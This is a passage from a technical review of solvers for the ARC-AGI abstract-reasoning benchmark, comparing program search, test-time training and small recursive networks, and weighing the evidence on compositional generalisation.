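Wind's enumeration could not include this program, because OR takes two grids. GridCoder can reach it because its network has learned from training tasks that halves are usually paired with each other, so the search doesn't have to try every pair of grids.

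GridCoder uses a network to assign a probability to each possible token at each position in a program. It discards the improbable tokens, builds every program that the remaining tokens allow, and scores each program by multiplying its tokens' probabilities. It then runs the programs on the demonstrations, highest score first, until one fits.

Ouellette prints the probabilities for a real evaluation task, in which the output is four copies of the input side by side. The first and third copies are flipped left to right. For each copy, the network gave these percentages:

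| Copy | Unchanged | Flip left to right | Half-turn | Flip top to bottom | Turn by 270° | Turn by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 | 17 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 43 | 22 | 15 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Third | 24 | 33 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth | 31 | 26 | 19 | 14 | 4 | 3 |

Taking the most likely entry in each row gives "unchanged, unchanged, flipped, unchanged", with a score of 0.56 × 0.43 × 0.33 × 0.31, or about 0.025. This is wrong, and a network working alone would have stopped there. The correct program is "flipped, unchanged, flipped, unchanged", which scores about 0.0075. Of the 6^4 = 1,296 ways to fill the four places, only 20 score higher by these figures, so the search reaches the correct program on about the 21st try.

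Of the 29 public evaluation tasks that GridCoder's first set of 74 operations could express, the network alone solved four and the network with search solved 23. Expanding the set to 98 operations raised the average time per task only from 4.7 to 5.7 seconds, and the score on all 400 public evaluation tasks rose from 5.75 to 8.25 per cent. The network's guidance had largely overcome the problem of having many choices at each step. But on the hidden test set, GridCoder scored 0 per cent with 74 operations and 1 per cent with 98.

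### What GridCoder could not do

In the four-copy task, the network spread its probability over different ways to transform each copy, but gave at least 99 per cent to each token that joins the copies together. Such high probabilities help when the structure is right, but when it is wrong the search fails because it never tries the alternatives. Ouellette found that GridCoder failed on a task with five copies in a row. Its training tasks had rows of at most four, and a program for five copies differs from one for four by five tokens, spread over all the program's levels.

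So the network and the search stalled at different points. The search could try any combination of its operations up to a few steps long. The network could propose programs of a dozen tokens or more, but only with structures found in its training tasks, as the closed-world argument predicts. Combining them helped only where the network was uncertain.

Ouellette traced the problem to GridCoder's network producing the whole program before any of it runs. When the network picks the third operation, it has the original pair of grids and the tokens so far, but not the grid that the first two operations would produce, so it falls back on familiar sequences. Ouellette had hoped the network would learn to track the intermediate grid internally, but the results indicated that it had not.

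To estimate what feedback would add, Ouellette ran the search a second time, starting from the output of a program the first search had already tried. For example, one three-step test task rotates a grid, doubles its width and then doubles its height. If the second search starts from the rotated grid, only two steps remain, and the training data contained many two-step tasks.

GridCoder solved one of ten tasks whose structure was new to it without feedback, and eight with feedback. Both versions failed the remaining two. One task needed copies in a 2 by 4 block, but the network went directly to a 3 by 3 block, which no later step could correct. The other task needed two copies of the smallest object side by side, but after cropping the object, the network gave almost no probability to copying it.

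The gain is large, but the evidence for it is limited. Ouellette made up nine of the ten tasks for the experiment, which only simulated a network that receives feedback and did not count the extra time. Ouellette later built the idea into a second version, GridCoder 2.

A search that runs each step also needs a good way to judge the result. Ouellette also tested a search that tries every operation on the current grid and keeps whichever result looks most like the target. It solved 13 of the 29 tasks when it measured similarity by counting matching cells, and 11 when a trained network scored the similarity. In the example with the two halves, taking the left half doesn't reliably raise either kind of score, because the step is useful only in combination with the right half and the OR that follows.

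### Symbolic search in 2026

Hand-built search has improved since then. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) presents FairlySymbolic, a solver that contains no neural network. Earlier programs fixed in advance what counts as an object. For each task, FairlySymbolic evolves together a parser that divides the grid into objects, a program that changes the objects, and a projector that draws the result. If a task treats diagonally touching cells as one object, the search can discover this along with the rule.

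It also gives partial credit to candidates that don't fully reproduce a demonstration, based on how closely the objects in the two grids match in number, colour, shape and position. On the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a search using this score solved 184 in two minutes per task. A search that counted only perfectly reproduced demonstrations solved 153, and one that generated candidates at random solved 107.

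FairlySymbolic solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 3 of the 120 in ARC-AGI-2. Its results show all three of the old causes of failure.

More time helped little. When Favole and colleagues raised the time limit from 14 to 64 minutes per task, the number of ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks with a program that fitted all the demonstrations rose from seven to ten, but the number solved stayed at three.

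Longer programs that fitted the demonstrations were more likely to fail the test. On the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, such programs were right on the test 95 per cent of the time if they had one rule and 47 per cent of the time if they had four or more. Length may not be the cause, since tasks that need longer programs may also be harder, but a larger space of programs does contain more that fit the demonstrations by chance.

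Program search also stalled partly because its languages lacked operations that some tasks needed. Favole and colleagues used the 160 concept tasks of Moskvichev and colleagues to find the gaps in their own solver's language, and added operations until its score on those tasks rose from 37 to 99 per cent. The solver then solved 110 ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, up from 73, but the number for ARC-AGI-2 stayed at three. The language still had no direct way to express some rules, such as "look up the colour in the key". One ARC-AGI-1 task needs this rule because a grey area serves as a colour key for the rest of the grid. The solver found a program that fitted both demonstrations without using the key, and failed the test.

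Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, got further on ARC-AGI-2 with AlexNot, another solver without a neural network. It looks for the program that best compresses the demonstrations, scoring programs on both shortness and accuracy. An evolutionary search proposes the programs, and hand-written pattern-matchers based on the Core Knowledge priors steer it towards promising ones. AlexNot keeps a weighted set of plausible programs rather than a single one.

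AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the equivalent of 16 tasks out of 120, using 30 seconds of processor time per task. Wind's program had scored 1.6 per cent on the semi-private tasks. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 per task, less than a five-thousandth of the $0.20 that ARC Prize lists for the winning entries of 2025. They also compare AlexNot's score with the 12.6 per cent achieved by that year's third-placed entry. This comparison somewhat favours AlexNot, because the 2025 entries were scored on private tasks, while anyone can study the public ones.

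AlexNot takes under five minutes to run on all 240 hidden tasks, which leaves nearly all of the twelve-hour allowance for another solver. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the combination scored 31.53 per cent on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC's own reported score in 2025 was 27.64 per cent, so the gain is roughly five tasks, and some of it could be luck. Combining solvers of different kinds also raised the score in 2020 and 2023. But in the 2026 competition the leading entries, all built on language models, passed 85 per cent. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept and do not argue for a return to purely symbolic methods.

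## How does training at test time raise scores?

NVARC, the neural system that Case and Danger combined with AlexNot, adjusts its network's weights on each hidden task's demonstration pairs before it predicts an answer. This is called test-time training. Chollet and colleagues trace its use on ARC to Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who began in 2023 and compete as MindsAI. The winning entries of 2024 and 2025 both relied on it.

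Developers normally train a network once and then freeze its weights. A frozen language model can still adapt to an ARC task to some extent by reading the demonstrations along with the test input, which researchers call in-context learning. Chollet and colleagues reported at the end of 2024 that no system predicting grids directly with frozen weights had scored above 11 per cent. Test-time training instead adjusts the weights for each task.

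### The procedure

Cole and Osman start from LongT5, an openly available language model that can read long inputs. The part of LongT5 that reads the task can use the text both before and after each piece, so it can process a demonstration's input grid with access to the output grid that follows. Most language models can use only the text before each piece, and models of this kind and similar size did substantially worse in Cole and Osman's tests.

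They then train the model on ARC-style tasks, many of which come from generator programs. Some generators pick random operations from a DSL, and the network learns to name those operations as well as to write the output grid. Learning both worked better than learning either alone. Ambiguous practice tasks did harm. For example, if the shape to copy is always both the largest and the leftmost, but the generator's rule is to copy the largest, a network trained on many such tasks learns to favour large shapes in general instead of using the evidence in the demonstrations. Cole and Osman therefore made their generated tasks more explicit than strictly necessary.

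When a hidden task arrives, the system turns its demonstrations into practice tasks. It holds back one pair and treats it as the test, with the other pairs as demonstrations. The system has the correct output for the held-back pair, so it can train on it. It also rotates or mirrors all the grids of a practice task in the same way, shuffles the colours consistently, and changes the order of the demonstrations. Here is the first demonstration of the invented flip-and-recolour task, before and after a quarter-turn clockwise and a change of colours (1 to 6, and 2 to 3):

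```
original              turned and recoloured
input     output      input     output
1 0 0     0 0 2       6 6 6     0 0 0
1 1 0     0 2 2       0 6 0     0 3 0
1 0 0     0 0 2       0 0 0     3 3 3
```

The rule changes with the grids and is now "flip top to bottom, then turn every non-zero cell into a 3". The altered task still makes sense because all its pairs have gone through the same change. A task with three demonstrations has three choices of held-back pair, two orders for the remaining pairs, eight orientations and 362,880 ways to shuffle the nine non-zero colours, which gives about 17 million versions. They contain no more information about the rule than the three original pairs, but the variety makes it harder for the network to memorise those pairs.

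The system briefly fine-tunes the network on a sample of these versions. Cole and Osman update every weight. Other teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a smaller set of added weights. For a 2,560 × 2,560 block of about 6.6 million weights, LoRA at rank 256 trains two thin blocks totalling about 1.3 million.

The adapted network then predicts the answer to the real test input several times, with the whole task rotated or mirrored differently each time. The system reverses the transformation on each predicted grid, counts how often each grid appears, and submits the most common ones. This voting works because a task has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones. If the network is right in three of eight orientations and makes a different mistake in each of the others, the correct grid gets three votes and each wrong grid gets one. Voting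 doesn't help if the network makes the same mistake in most orientations.

### How much each step adds

Cole and Osman measured the effect on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The system had two hours on one graphics processor for all 100 tasks, or 72 seconds per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Network | Frozen, no voting | Frozen, with voting | Test-time training and voting |
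|---|---|---|---|
| Base size, all the practice data | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Small, about a tenth of the data | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Large, about a tenth of the data | 10 | 18 | 26 |

Voting multiplied the base network's score by 2.6, and test-time training then tripled it. The large network scored 18 per cent with frozen weights, so the 11 per cent ceiling that Chollet and colleagues reported was too low.

With frozen weights, the large network beat the base one, even though it had trained on far less data. With test-time training, the base network won by 39 to 26. Cole and Osman suggest that long practice on ARC-style tasks leaves a network better prepared to adapt. The comparison can't establish this, because the networks also differed in size, and a large network takes longer to fine-tune, which matters under the two-hour limit.

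One of two proposed explanations for the gain from test-time training is that it can correct a wrong initial guess at the rule. In one task, the answer is the colour of the line that crosses no other line. A solver might choose the thinnest line instead, because the first few examples fit that rule too. A practice task built from another example can expose the mistake, and the weight update then steers the network away from it.

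The other explanation is that training makes the network more precise, which matters because ARC counts a grid as wrong if any cell is wrong. If a network gets each cell right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a 100-cell grid entirely right only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per cell, that rises to 90 per cent. A little training on the task could therefore raise the score considerably even when the network already had the right rule. Cole and Osman did not measure how much of the gain came from each source. Neither explanation requires the network to compose a rule with a new structure.

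### The winners of 2024

Chollet and colleagues report that an improved version of Cole and Osman's system achieved the highest score of 2024, 55.5 per cent. Cole and Osman give the score as 58 per cent. Their team chose not to publish its code, so it was ineligible for a prize. First place went to the ARChitects (Daniel Franzen, Jan Disselhoff and David Hartmann), who scored 53.5 per cent using test-time training on a language model with 8 billion weights.

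The ARChitects replaced voting with a more selective procedure, which Nguyen and Trinh describe. The network writes a grid cell by cell, assigning a probability to each choice. The system explores the alternatives and abandons any partial grid once its overall probability falls below a cut-off. It then ranks the finished grids by multiplying the probabilities the network assigns them in the original task and in turned or mirrored versions of it. For example, if one grid has a probability of 0.5 in the original orientation and 0.01 after a quarter-turn, and another has 0.3 and 0.2, the products are 0.005 and 0.06, so the second ranks higher.

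Akyürek, Damani and colleagues also used held-back demonstrations as practice tasks in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024). Chollet and colleagues report that the Akyürek team's model, also with 8 billion weights, scored 53 per cent on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The Akyürek team's joint entry with another team scored 62.8 per cent on those tasks and 47.5 per cent on the semi-private ones.

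The Kaggle entries behind these results could each use about $10 of computing power, while the separate leaderboard for commercial models allowed up to $10,000. The best score on that leaderboard was 53.6 per cent, from a system that used a commercial language model to write and revise programs. The sets of hidden tasks differed, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but a budget a thousand times larger brought no clear advantage.

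### NVARC and generated data

In 2025 the competition moved to the harder tasks of ARC-AGI-2, and scores fell. NVARC won with 24.03 per cent, a new system from the ARChitects came second with 16.53 per cent, and MindsAI came third with 12.64 per cent.

Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the chip company NVIDIA built NVARC. Its network has 4 billion weights, half as many as the ARChitects used in 2024. A larger model that reasoned at length about each hidden task would have exceeded the competition's time limit, so, according to NVIDIA, the team did the heavy reasoning in advance. They used openly available language models to generate varied ARC-style puzzles in several stages, and trained the small network on them. Nguyen and Trinh put the training data at 3.26 million samples, counting altered copies. The data also included existing collections such as RE-ARC, a set of programs that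 generate new examples of the public training tasks.

At test time, NVARC follows the ARChitects' 2024 design and trains with LoRA on each task. According to ARC Prize, the winning entry also contained components based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a much smaller network. NVARC's score reflects generated data, test-time training and a combination of models, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of test-time training alone than Cole and Osman's table.

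### Induction and transduction

The systems described so far predict the output grid directly, which ARC researchers call transduction. Induction means writing a program that reproduces the demonstrations, then running it on the test input. Chollet and colleagues write that the two approaches solved different tasks from the time transduction first scored above zero, in late 2023.

Wen-Ding Li and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, which won the competition's first paper prize in 2024. They had a language model write new puzzle generators based on example programs, then used the resulting tasks to train one network to write programs (induction) and another to write grids (transduction). According to Cole and Osman, induction did better on tasks that require exact symbolic steps, and transduction on more perceptual ones.

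Two invented tasks illustrate why. In one, the output is a row with as many red cells as there are blue shapes in the input. A program counts seventeen shapes as reliably as three, while a network that writes the row directly may stop one cell early. In the other, the solver must remove stray marks from a rough drawing of a house. A network may be good at picking out the marks that don't belong, but a program needs an exact definition of a stray mark.

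Combining the approaches therefore tends to raise the score. Akyürek and colleagues combined their approach with that of Li's team in a joint entry, which probably explains much of the rise from 53 to 62.8 per cent on the public evaluation tasks. Nguyen and Trinh used the two permitted attempts in a similar way in 2026. Their reasoning model first worked out a grid and then wrote a Python program. If the program reproduced the demonstrations, its output served as a second answer, which was usually right.

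Chollet and colleagues wrote that neither induction nor transduction alone scored much above 40 per cent in 2024, so only a combination could compete for the top. That figure is probably too low for transduction, since Nguyen and Trinh mention no program-writing component in their account of the ARChitects' system, which scored 53.5 per cent. By December 2026 induction had also far exceeded 40 per cent, as Frieder scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 with language-model agents that write and test programs.

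### CompressARC: learning from one task

Unlike the systems above, which all begin with a language model, CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, begins with random weights. It has only 76,000 weights and trains only on the task it is solving, then starts over for the next one.

CompressARC follows the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest complete description, counting both the rule and any corrections needed where the rule goes wrong. In the flip-and-recolour task, listing the 18 cells of the two demonstration outputs takes about 3.3 bits per cell, or 60 bits in total. The small DSL with eleven operations has 121 two-step programs, so naming the right one takes about 7 bits, and that program reproduces both outputs without corrections. The rival rule, which recolours only the 1s and 3s, also reproduces them,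 but naming its two extra colours adds roughly 7 bits. The shorter description is therefore "everything becomes a 2", which is also the rule a person would choose.

CompressARC applies this principle by using a neural network as the program and ordinary training in place of a search through programs. Training reduces a loss that approximates the length of the description. One term of the loss measures the information in the network's weights and internal code, and another measures its errors in reproducing the task's grids. Vakde points out in an earlier post, *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, that CompressARC learns to reproduce the input grids as well as the outputs, whereas most ARC systems learn only the outputs. Its prediction for the missing test output comes from the same compressed description.

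Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC solves 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes per task on a consumer graphics card, and 4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. This is the strongest evidence that some ARC tasks need no practice data. The system does have priors, however, because Liao and Gu designed the network to be equivariant, so a change to the input such as swapping two colours produces the same change in the output.

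### The Hierarchical and Tiny Recursive Models

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), also start from random weights, but they improve an answer in repeated passes. TRM, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and a separate set of internal notes. In each of up to 16 steps, it updates the notes several times, using the task, the draft and the notes themselves, and then revises the draft. During training, the system compares the draft with the correct answer after each step, which is called deep supervision. TRM scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and its paper won first prize in 2025.

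ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025, examined which parts of HRM's design mattered. Vakde writes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that ARC Prize attributed the success of HRM and TRM to the recursive loops and deep supervision. Vakde considers this conclusion premature. Vakde's own network is a transformer, the standard design behind language models, with eight layers and no recursion. It scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, almost matching TRM on both.

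Vakde removed parts of the transformer to see which ones mattered. One was a position code that gives each cell three coordinates instead of a single place in a line of text. Another was the task embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns for each task and that can store information about the task's rule. Without either one, the score on ARC-AGI-1 fell to 24 per cent.

TRM also has task embeddings, which Vakde estimates contain more than 100 million weights. If so, "7 million" is the size of only the part of the network that is active on every task. The embeddings also make the system somewhat like a lookup table, so it is less clear what produces the performance.

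Vakde's result shows that recursion isn't necessary for a score of about 45 per cent, though it may still help a network of a given size. Later versions of TRM suggest that the amount of training also matters a lot. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) simplified TRM's design but kept its training data and training length, and reached 50.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* reached about 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks with twice as much training and added RE-ARC data.

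### What data do the small networks see?

CompressARC trains a network from scratch on one task, using only that task's examples. Chollet and colleagues describe HRM and TRM the same way, but Vakde notes that both train on all the test tasks at once, as Vakde's transformer does. A single network learns from the demonstration pairs of every evaluation task, along with the public training tasks and the 160 concept tasks of Moskvichev and colleagues. The correct test outputs stay hidden throughout.

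Vakde's transformer scored 20 per cent when it trained on each task separately, the same as CompressARC. Vakde accepts that critics have a point when they call joint training unrealistic, since a person can learn a new task without first studying hundreds of others from the same test.

A network trained on one set of tasks also needs more training before it can attempt another. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) started with a TRM that solved 10 per cent of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 and fine-tuned it on the semi-private tasks within Kaggle's limits. The fine-tuned model scored 6.67 per cent, equivalent to 8 tasks out of 120, compared with 12 for the public score. Updating all the weights worked better than using LoRA or training only the task embeddings.

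Other small networks rely on practice data and keep their weights fixed during the test. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a network with 150 million weights, trained on several collections of ARC-style tasks, many of them artificial. The network adapts to a new task by in-context learning and scored 29.5 per cent on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, taking less than a second per task. An independent audit reproduced the score.

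| System | Weights | Other training data | Use of the scored tasks' demonstrations | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | None | Trains on one task at a time | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | 7 million, plus task embeddings | Public ARC tasks and concept tasks | Trains on all tasks together | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | Not stated | Public ARC tasks and concept tasks | Trains on all tasks together | 44% | 7% |
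| *BDH-CQ* | 150 million | Public and artificial ARC-style tasks | Reads them with fixed weights | 29.5% | Not stated |
| NVARC | 4 billion | Text, then 3.26 million ARC-style samples | Trains on one task at a time | Not stated | 24.03% (private set) |

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) makes the broader objection that systems trained on ARC tasks absorb the benchmark's distribution into their weights, whether they start from scratch or from a language model. The objection applies to every system in the table except CompressARC. It resembles Pfister and Jud's complaint that ARC ignores the training done before the test.

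A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how efficiently it learns. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in 2026. It scored well above NVARC's winning result from 2025 with about one-fiftieth of the weights. Faisal doesn't say what data the network learned from. If it trained on millions of artificial puzzles, as NVARC did, the result shows mainly that such training can work without a language model. If it used only ARC's own public tasks, it learned far more from the same material than TRM did.

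## Can test-time training compose rules in new ways?

When test-time training raises a network's score, the weight updates may have built a rule that the network never had, or made it use one it had learned earlier. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened in a language model, because they have no list of what it trained on. Ouellette (2025) addressed this by training networks only on examples of 14 known rules, then testing them on seven new rules that combine the same operations differently.

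### The training and test rules

The 14 training rules use six operations: flipping a grid left to right, flipping it top to bottom, turning every non-zero cell green, and shifting the contents one cell right, up or down. Cells that a shift pushes over the edge disappear. Six rules use a single operation, and the other eight combine two, such as a top-to-bottom flip followed by a shift to the right.

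The networks practise each flip separately but never see a task that combines the two into a half-turn. They also never see a shift to the left, though flipping a grid left to right, shifting it right and flipping it back produces one. No test rule has the same overall effect as a training rule, so all seven are new even under the strict definition that Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues proposed.

Because Ouellette generated all the training data, contamination can't explain a correct answer. A network that starts from random weights and is trained only on these 14 rules cannot have learned half-turns from a website or a company's collection of artificial puzzles. Ouellette also removed the rotations and reflections that would have turned some training tasks into test tasks. The one system of the five that could have been contaminated is AlphaEvolve, which used a commercial language model with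 unknown training data, but it scored too low for contamination to matter.

### How GridCoder 2 builds a program

GridCoder 2 is Ouellette's successor to GridCoder, whose network writes a whole program before any of it runs. GridCoder 2 instead uses execution-guided synthesis, running each instruction before choosing the next. Zohar and Wolf used this method in 2018 to write programs more than twice as long as earlier systems could.

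The DSL has 34 small operations. In Ouellette's example, four instructions turn every non-zero cell into a 2. Here they are applied to the first grid of the flip-and-recolour task:

```
input grid:  1 0 0 / 1 1 0 / 1 0 0

1. equal       Is each cell 0?              no yes yes / no no yes / no yes yes
2. switch      If yes, 0; if no, 2          2 0 0 / 2 2 0 / 2 0 0
3. del         Delete the yes/no list
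4. set_pixels  Write the colours from       2 0 0 / 2 2 0 / 2 0 0
               step 2 into the grid
```

After each instruction, the system encodes the result and adds it to what the network reads, along with the original input and the target grid. Suppose the task is to flip the grid left to right and then shift it right. Once the system has run the flip, only a shift to the right remains, which the network has practised.

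The system uses a search to handle the network's uncertainty. At each step, the network proposes every instruction to which it gives a probability above 1 per cent. The system multiplies the probabilities along each partial program and extends the most probable program. For example, if two opening instructions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, it runs the first. If the best continuation of that opening has a probability of 0.4, the two-step program has a probability of 0.24, so the system tries the other opening next. It stops when a program produces the target grids or the time runs out.

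### The other four systems

- The original GridCoder uses its older DSL of larger operations.
- The network without search is GridCoder 2's own network. It runs the most probable instruction at each step and never goes back to try another.
- The test-time training system is Omni-ARC, which Ouellette describes as the runner-up in the 2024 competition. It uses Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion weights, but Ouellette discarded the pretrained weights and trained it from scratch. It then trains a LoRA adapter on three pairs from each test task, predicts the output grid eight times and takes the most common answer.
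- AlphaEvolve has a language model write Python programs and repeatedly improve them. Ouellette used an open-source version with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and scored each program by its share of matching cells.

The program-writing networks were trained on 200,000 input-output pairs, and the test-time training network on 800,000. Every system had three minutes for each test instance, roughly the average the Kaggle competition allows. Each rule had ten instances, with different grids.

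### Results

| Test rule | Network without search | GridCoder | GridCoder 2 | Test-time training | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shift right, turn green | 10% | 70% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 2. Flip left to right, shift right | 0% | 90% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| 3. Shift diagonally, up and right | 10% | 70% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| 4. Half-turn | 40% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5. Flip left to right, shift right, flip top to bottom | 0% | 10% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
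| 6. Turn green, shift diagonally | 0% | 0% | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| 7. Shift left | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| All seven | 10% | 43% | 80% | 10% | 14% |

GridCoder 2 solved 56 of the 70 instances, and the test-time training system solved seven. Five repeated runs gave nearly the same totals, but the sample included only seven rules.

Search made the largest difference: the same network scored 10 per cent without it. The original GridCoder did well on rules with two operations but almost always failed on those with three. GridCoder 2's advantage on the longer rules fits the idea that feedback helps, but the two systems also have different DSLs and networks.

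On the first rule, AlphaEvolve found the recolouring immediately but never found the shift. Its low score is weak evidence about its method, because Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for another system that evolves programs, using Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GridCoder 2 sometimes found shorter programs than the ones Ouellette wrote. In one case, it flipped a grid and shifted it right without clearing the leftmost column, because that column was already empty. Ouellette presents this as a more efficient solution, but the program would fail on a grid whose leftmost column was not empty after the flip.

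Ouellette also tested GridCoder 2 on real ARC tasks, the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2, after enlarging the DSL to 45 operations and adding six training rules. The DSL could express solutions to only 18 of the tasks, largely because it had no way to detect objects. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of the 18, and the network without search solved five. Ouellette reports no test-time training result for these tasks.

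### Where do the gains of test-time training come from?

Omni-ARC's result of 10 per cent is hard to reconcile with the success of test-time training in the competitions. To investigate this discrepancy, Ouellette restored the pretrained weights of Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct and the rotated and mirrored copies of the training tasks, both of which the controlled experiment had removed.

| Test rule | From scratch, test-time training only | From scratch, with copies and test-time training | Pretrained, with copies, no test-time training | Pretrained, with copies and test-time training |
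|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shift right, turn green | 10% | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| 2. Flip left to right, shift right | 10% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 3. Shift diagonally, up and right | 40% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| 4. Half-turn | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| 5. Flip left to right, shift right, flip top to bottom | 0% | 0% | 10% | 80% |
| 6. Turn green, shift diagonally | 10% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 7. Shift left | 0% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
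| All seven | 10% | 36% | 50% | 90% |

With everything restored, the system scored 90 per cent, ten points above GridCoder 2.

The copies helped mainly by turning test rules into training rules. Mirroring the shift to the right produces rule 7, and a quarter-turn changes "flip top to bottom, then shift up" into "flip left to right, then shift right", which is rule 2. These two test rules account for 15 of the 18 extra instances that the copies helped the from-scratch network solve.

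Pretraining made a larger difference, raising the score from 36 to 90 per cent. Ouellette suggests that pretraining had already exposed the model to similar operations on tables of numbers, such as moving elements, replacing values and flipping around an axis. Without test-time training, the pretrained model scored 50 per cent. Ouellette concludes that test-time training mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has but would otherwise fail to use. He found no substantial evidence that test-time training enables a model to learn new tasks.

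This conclusion is stronger than the data support. Three quarters of the pretrained model's gain from test-time training came from rules 4, 5 and 6, where the copies didn't help the network trained from scratch. The pretrained model may already have learned the half-turn, since it amounts to listing all the cells in reverse order. It is less likely to have met "turn green, then shift diagonally" as a single rule, and it solved none of those instances before test-time training and 90 per cent afterwards. This would be compositional generalisation if the model knew only the separate operations and the weight updates combined them, but not if it already knew the combination and the updates only brought it out. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because restoring the pretrained weights also restored whatever the model had learned from its unknown training data.

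### The dispute with Akyürek and colleagues

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* claims that test-time training greatly improves language models on out-of-distribution tasks. Its main evidence is that an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 rose from 18.3 to 47.1 per cent. In MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning*, Akyürek called the process "genuine learning" that models can't do on their own after release.

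Ouellette accepts the rise but disputes the explanation, because the model had trained on text of unknown content, the test tasks were public, and the artificial practice tasks and their rotated copies could have overlapped with them. Akyürek and colleagues concede that the model may have seen the public tasks during pretraining, but note that it did badly on them before fine-tuning.

Cole and Osman's gain from test-time training came on the private set, which answers part of the objection because memorised test tasks can't explain it. Their network could still have been trained on similar rules through its artificial practice puzzles. Neither side has shown how different the hidden rules were from the rules in training.

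Another result in Akyürek and colleagues' paper fits Ouellette's view better. They also tried test-time training on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly language-based tasks, and it raised the average score from 50.5 to 57.8 per cent. But the score fell from 85.7 to 80.4 per cent on evaluating logical expressions, which takes several steps in order. They suggest that test-time training helps more with structured patterns than with step-by-step computation.

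### How fair was the comparison?

The test-time training network trained on four times as many grid pairs as GridCoder 2, which Ouellette regards as an advantage for test-time training. But GridCoder 2 also trained on the correct program for each pair, one instruction at a time, with the result of every step, while the other network received only the first and last grids. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues found that intermediate results like these were decisive for handling new combinations. Some of the 70-point gap may therefore come from the training data rather than the difference between search and weight updates.

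Fourteen rules are also very few. An idealised learner can master every three-step chain of six operations from about 45 randomly chosen training tasks, according to Abedsoltan and colleagues' formula. Competition systems train on hundreds or thousands of rules.

Ouellette also chose the test rules and wrote the DSL, which contained everything needed to solve them. This matters because the enlarged DSL in the third experiment covered fewer than 2 per cent of the real tasks.

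Finally, the test-time training was short. The three-minute limit allowed about 60 updates, or roughly a thousand practice examples at the default setting of 16 per update. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) gave TRM and VARC (the image-based network from *ARC Is a Vision Problem*) either about 15,000 or about 300,000 practice pairs for a typical task, and the larger number raised the score in every comparison.

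### Can it work without earlier knowledge?

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck also ran both networks from random weights, with no training before the test. VARC solved 26.1 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks in about 112 seconds each, which is within Ouellette's time limit, though on a faster processor. It solved 35.5 per cent with about half an hour per task, and TRM solved 19.6 per cent with about 23 minutes per task. Neither network had learned anything from other tasks beforehand, so test-time training can produce a rule that a network did not already have.

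Even without pretraining, the design of the network supplies some knowledge. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) compared their CompressARC with a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, training each only on the puzzle being solved. CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the evaluation tasks, and the U-Net solved 0.75 per cent. Learning one rule from its own demonstrations is also different from combining rules learned earlier, which is what Ouellette set out to test.

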